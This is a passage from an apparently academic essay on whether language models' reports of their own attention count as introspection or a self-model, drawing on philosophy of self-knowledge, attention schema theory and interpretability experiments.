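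Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be part of introspection, as long as the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into words. Their random-direction control is also evidence against the idea that the model responds to every disturbance. But it doesn't answer the objection about prompts, because inserting a strange word is a much milder manipulation than telling a model it is obsessed. A closer equivalent would be a prompt that makes one of the ten words unusually prominent, for instance by telling the model it can't stop thinking about the sixth. If the model then reported an injection at the sixth word, its correct answers in the original task might only show that it picked out whatever was most active.

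### Shifting attention first and asking afterwards

None of these experiments shifts a model's attention during an ordinary task and then asks the model what it focused on. Afendulev and colleagues ask about an earlier answer, but they alter the cached vectors, not the attention that produced them. Zou and colleagues alter attention, but they do it while the model is reporting. Lindsey, Lederman and Mahowald, and Singh and colleagues inject concepts instead.

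The missing experiment could use the two-deadline e-mail. While the model answers, researchers would force the heads that fetch the date to read it from sentence 3 in one run and from sentence 5 in another. The answer would be "14 March" both times, so any reader working from the text would have to make the same guess for both runs. The researchers would need to restore normal attention before asking the model which sentence it had relied on. Otherwise they might also redirect the heads that fetch the reply, and the report could change for the same reason that the router heads changed the reported position.

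## Is inference about oneself a rival to a self-model or a form of one?

On two views, a model could infer its focus from public evidence and also have a self-model, even though being able to work out its report this way seems to make a self-model unnecessary. Some philosophers think that people know much of their own minds by inference. Attention schema theory holds that the brain models its own attention with machinery that also models other people's.

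The e-mail that states its deadline twice is a good test case. Sentences 3 and 5 both give 14 March as the report's due date. Removing sentences from the e-mail shows that the model depended on sentence 5, and the model correctly identifies that sentence as the one it depended on. Whether its answer counts as self-knowledge depends on how the model arrived at it and on how strict the standard is.

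### Thin and thick definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. This thin definition still excludes some reports. When they asked Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. Gemini couldn't have done that, and they concluded that the account was probably an imitation of how human writers describe their work.

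Song and colleagues propose a stricter definition of introspection, under which the model must also be more reliable than any outsider who uses no more computation. They propose this because they hope introspection will let people bypass external evaluators, and a report that an evaluator could have written from the same text doesn't help with that.

The table applies both definitions to three ways in which the model could have arrived at "sentence 5".

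| Source of the report | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Habit: the model always names the later of two matching sentences | Not introspection, because it would have said the same whichever sentence it had used | Not introspection, because an outsider can apply the same rule |
| Clue: the model answered "14 March, as the board meets on the 15th" and infers the source from that wording | Introspection, because using sentence 5 shaped the answer, which shaped the report | Not introspection, because an outsider can read the same answer |
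| Trace: the model reads a stored internal mark on the sentence it used | Introspection, because the mark links the earlier use to the report | Introspection, if no outsider does as well with as little computation |

The definitions differ only on which clues count. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey favors the stricter one. He would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states and exclude inferences that a model draws from its own output. He treats self-modelling as a separate subject that also deserves study. In his terms, a model that works out its focus from its own wording could be modelling itself without introspecting.

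The thin definition is harder to apply when the question about focus comes in a later turn. Comșa and Shanahan point out that any language model could receive another model's conversation and carry on as if it had taken part. They therefore doubt reports about earlier turns, so they had Gemini write its text and reflect on it in a single response. By that standard, the model should give its answer and its focus report together. Doing so makes it more plausible that one entity produced both, but it hardly changes the information available to the model, because later tokens can attend to the same cached vectors either way.

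### Mind-reading turned on oneself

Comșa and Shanahan base their definition on a family of theories that say people understand themselves with the same "theory of mind" they use to make sense of others. On these theories, people might rationalise something they have just done, simulate what they would do next, or talk to themselves about the situation. The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a view of this kind in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). As Singh and colleagues summarise it, people learn about their own states through the same inferences they use to attribute states to others.

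If Carruthers is right, a great deal of human self-knowledge comes from inference, so a model's use of inference can't rule out self-knowledge. Someone who hears herself say "as the board meets on the 15th" and realises that she must have taken the date from the last line has learned something about herself.

A person may also have evidence that nobody else has, such as words they say silently to themselves. A model that reasons in hidden text is in a similar position. If the hidden text mentions the board meeting, the model can infer that it used sentence 5. An outsider could make the same inference from the text but can't see it.

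The philosopher Alex Byrne distinguishes two often conflated ways in which access to one's own mind may be special. It may be more secure than other people's access to it, or it may depend on a method that only the subject can use. Either can occur without the other. A model might have its own method, such as reading a noisy trace of its focus, yet name the right sentence only 60% of the time while a well-informed outsider gets 75%. A model that simply reads more carefully than the available outsiders would have more secure knowledge, but by a method open to everyone. Song and colleagues require both for privileged self-access, which they describe as comparatively reliable access in a manner not available to a third party.

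Byrne's account of self-knowledge complicates the idea of public evidence. Singh and colleagues cite his *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018) for the view that you can find out whether you believe something by considering whether it is true. To find out whether you believe it's raining, you look out of the window. Anyone else who looked out of the same window would learn what they themselves believe. So people can use only public evidence and still each learn only about themselves. Self-simulation has the same feature, and the outsiders in *Looking Inward* that had learned to predict another model tended to describe their own behaviour.

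The method works less well for focus. You can look at the weather to find out what you now believe about it. A model can look at the e-mail again to find where the date is, but this won't show which copy it took the date from earlier.

### Whose answer was it?

In the philosophy preprint *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova (2025) argues that language models' self-reports rest on the wrong kind of information. A person who introspects can be wrong about whether they are hungry or angry but, on a widely held view, not about whose hunger or anger it is. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Zakharova quotes the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who held that a person who feels hungry can't sensibly wonder, "Someone is hungry all right, but is it me?" One explanation for this immunity is that some sources of information are only ever about oneself. If you feel your arm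 moving, for example, you don't need a further belief about whose arm it is.

Zakharova applies this to the report in which Gemini judged its temperature from a sentence it had written. She compares it to a person who writes a paragraph about elephants, notices how muddled it is, and concludes that they must have been anxious. The same paragraph in someone else's hand would support the same conclusion about its writer. Gemini could likewise have judged another model's sentence, so it can always ask whether the high temperature is its own. (She suggested testing whether models judge their own text better than other models' text, and Song and colleagues' temperature study found no such advantage.)

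Her argument also applies to a focus report based on a clue in the answer. The clue is evidence that whoever wrote the answer used sentence 5, but not that the writer was the model now reading it.

The best reply is that some self-reports don't rest on text. In the cache experiment by Afendulev and colleagues, models' reports of where an answer came from changed with the cached vectors even when the words stayed the same. But the models also made the kind of mistake Zakharova describes when they treated vectors from another conversation as a record of their own answer.

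Whether that undermines the reply depends on a philosophical dispute she describes. Gareth Evans considered people whose apparent memories derive from someone else's past. He held that they have only "quasi-memory", so their mistakes don't show that ordinary memory is open to the same error. Shoemaker thought that if such a mistake is possible, the judgement must have depended on identifying the subject all along. On Evans's view, transplanting the vectors would break the normal connection, so it would tell us little about reports that use an intact one.

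In a more ordinary case, someone pastes model B's answer into a conversation with model A as if A had written it. A computes its own vectors while reading that answer, and these might mark sentence 5. A could then report "I relied on sentence 5" about an answer it never gave. Access to its own processing wouldn't prevent this error, because A would still be wrong about which model had answered.

This may be a good reason not to call the report introspection, but it's a weaker reason to deny that the model has a self-model. A brain can correct its model of its arm by looking at the arm, which everyone else in the room can see too. Zakharova acknowledges that philosophers still debate whether introspection must be immune to this error.

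She argues separately that language models lack a persistent subject. Different data centres may process different steps of a conversation, and in her view the stored text that connects the steps doesn't provide the right kind of psychological continuity. This matters for the claim "I used sentence 5 a moment ago", but less for a self-model of attention, which only has to describe what the system is attending to now.

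### One model for oneself and other people

An early version of attention schema theory started from social perception. Graziano and Kastner (2011), in *Human consciousness and its relationship to social neuroscience*, proposed that people have specialised neural machinery for modelling other minds and that awareness is one of its products. According to the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, they held that a single mechanism works out both what other people are aware of and what we ourselves are aware of. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, put more emphasis on control, proposing that the brain directs its attention better when it has a simplified model of attention.

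There is limited evidence of overlap. Guterstam, Bio and colleagues (2021), in *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention*, scanned the brains of 32 people while they read short stories. In one story, Kevin notices a bright red tie in his closet. In another version he looks for it, and two further versions replace Kevin with "you". The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish, from brain activity, whether something had caught the character's attention or the character had directed it. In the left temporo-parietal junction, a region involved in thinking about other minds, the classifier was right 52.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

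The researchers had predicted that how strongly the brain encodes this difference would depend on whether a story was about oneself or someone else, but they found no sign of that. They then trained a classifier on one kind of story and tested it on the other, and it was right 51.9% of the time (p = 0.039). The effect is small, and they hadn't planned the test in advance. More importantly, someone who reads "you notice the tie" isn't attending to a tie. The result suggests that people represent attention similarly in stories about themselves and others, but it doesn't show that they use the same mechanism to track their own current attention.

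If the theory is nevertheless right about shared machinery, a system with an attention schema should be good at judging what other readers would notice. So Brandl and Eberle's finding that models tend to pick out many of the same words as people is not evidence against a schema, but it is only weak evidence for one, because a model could learn what people notice from human commentary alone.

### Knowing readers, knowing oneself and tracking the present

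What a model knows about attention can come in three grades, and only one of them is what the theory calls a schema.

A *model of readers in general* includes facts like "people look for dates when they want to know a deadline." In the e-mail, this fact narrows the choice to sentences 3 and 5.

*Standing knowledge about oneself* could include the fact that the model usually depends on the later of two copies. That would lead the model to name sentence 5, even on the rare occasions when it used sentence 3. The models that learned random preferences and then reported them may have had this kind of knowledge.

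*Tracking one's present state* requires a representation that changes when attention moves from one sentence to the other. According to attention schema theory, the system also uses this representation to direct its attention, for example by returning to sentence 5 after an interruption.

The theory requires a schema to track attention, but the schema would also contain general knowledge. Guterstam and colleagues expect a model of other people's attention to include how quickly attention moves between items, how clutter and conspicuous objects affect it, and how it affects thought and memory. A body schema must likewise combine lasting facts, such as the length of an arm, with the arm's current position.

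So a schema involves inference, and the evidence it uses is what matters. To model someone else's attention, people use gaze, posture, speech and the situation. On the telephone, they can often tell that the other person is distracted. To model its own attention, a system could combine the same general knowledge with signals from that attention. If a language model infers its focus from the text alone, that inference is a rival explanation to a self-model of attention. If it also uses signals from its current state, and the result helps guide its attention, the inference is part of the self-model.

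General knowledge can also hide such a signal. Suppose the model depends on the later sentence in 80% of e-mails, and it has a trace that points to the right sentence 70% of the time. When the trace points to sentence 3, the two possibilities compare as follows:

- the model used sentence 3, and the trace is right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14
- the model used sentence 5, and the trace is wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

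Sentence 5 is still the better guess, with a probability of 63%, and the probability is 90% when the trace points to sentence 5. A model that combines its evidence correctly will therefore always name sentence 5 and be right 80% of the time, the same as an outsider who knows its habit but has no access to the trace. Only the model's confidence would show that it has any information about its own state.

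A tie with outsiders is therefore weaker evidence against a schema than it seems. It would be stronger evidence in e-mails where both sentences are equally likely in advance, because there the same trace would make the model right 70% of the time, while an outsider could only guess. Even then, a tie might mean that the trace had faded, since a schema describes present attention and focus reports are usually about past attention.

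Zakharova would object that monitoring and control are too common to count as introspection. She imagines a house in which thermostats measure the temperature of every room, adjust the heating and send updates to the owner's phone. Nobody would say that this system introspects. But these thermostats measure the rooms. A closer equivalent of an attention schema would be a record of the heating system's own activity, such as which rooms it was sending the most heat to. The system would use this record to control where it sent heat next. This might still not be introspection, but it would be a simple self-model.

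### A representation of a representation

Singh and colleagues also require what they call second-order computation, meaning that the state behind a self-report must represent something about another state of the system. They compare this to reflection in some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every transformer uses its internal states, but it doesn't necessarily represent anything about them.

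Their rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal vector is large enough doesn't meet this condition, because the size of the vector merely triggers the sentence. Singh and colleagues liken this to a bimetallic strip, which bends as it warms up. Saying that the strip represents the temperature adds little unless some system uses the strip as a stand-in for it.

The model with two deadlines could follow a rule of the same kind. Perhaps some stored value tends to be highest at the sentence that supplied the date, and the model names whichever sentence has the highest value. Comșa and Shanahan would have to accept this as introspection. So would Song and colleagues if no outsider did as well as cheaply, although they mention that one could amend their definition to exclude very low-level states, such as the value of a single neuron. Singh and colleagues would ask for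 more evidence, and they describe what would help:

- **Appropriate generality.** If the value represents what the model relied on, it should also work when the model relied on something other than a date, such as a user's suggestion.
- **Use elsewhere in the system.** Other processes should treat the value as information about the model's processing. The model might express more doubt, for instance, when it had relied on an ambiguous sentence.
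- **Separation from the cue.** Researchers could look for sentences with a high value that the model didn't use, and sentences it used that have a low value. If the reports follow the value in these cases, it is only a cue.

Singh and colleagues direct this condition at the claim that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their hidden states, not at every view of self-knowledge. They say the inferential view, which they associate with Carruthers, is easier to satisfy.

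Attention schema theory falls on the more demanding side. *Illusionism Big and Small* describes it as a version of higher-order theory, because attention is one process in the brain and the schema is a model of that process. But the schema isn't an explicit thought, so a system could have one without ever forming the sentence "I am attending to sentence 5", or form that sentence without having a schema. For example, the module that Saxena and colleagues added to a transformer models attention and helps to steer it but produces no reports.

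Singh and colleagues admit they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. It might be the information the state carries, its function, its structure, or how the rest of the system uses it. If representation depends on use, a small change could turn the rule about the highest value into a rudimentary self-model. The model would only have to use the same value to locate sentence 5 again when it checks its answer. If representation depends on function, that change might not be enough, because training would also need to have shaped the value for that purpose.
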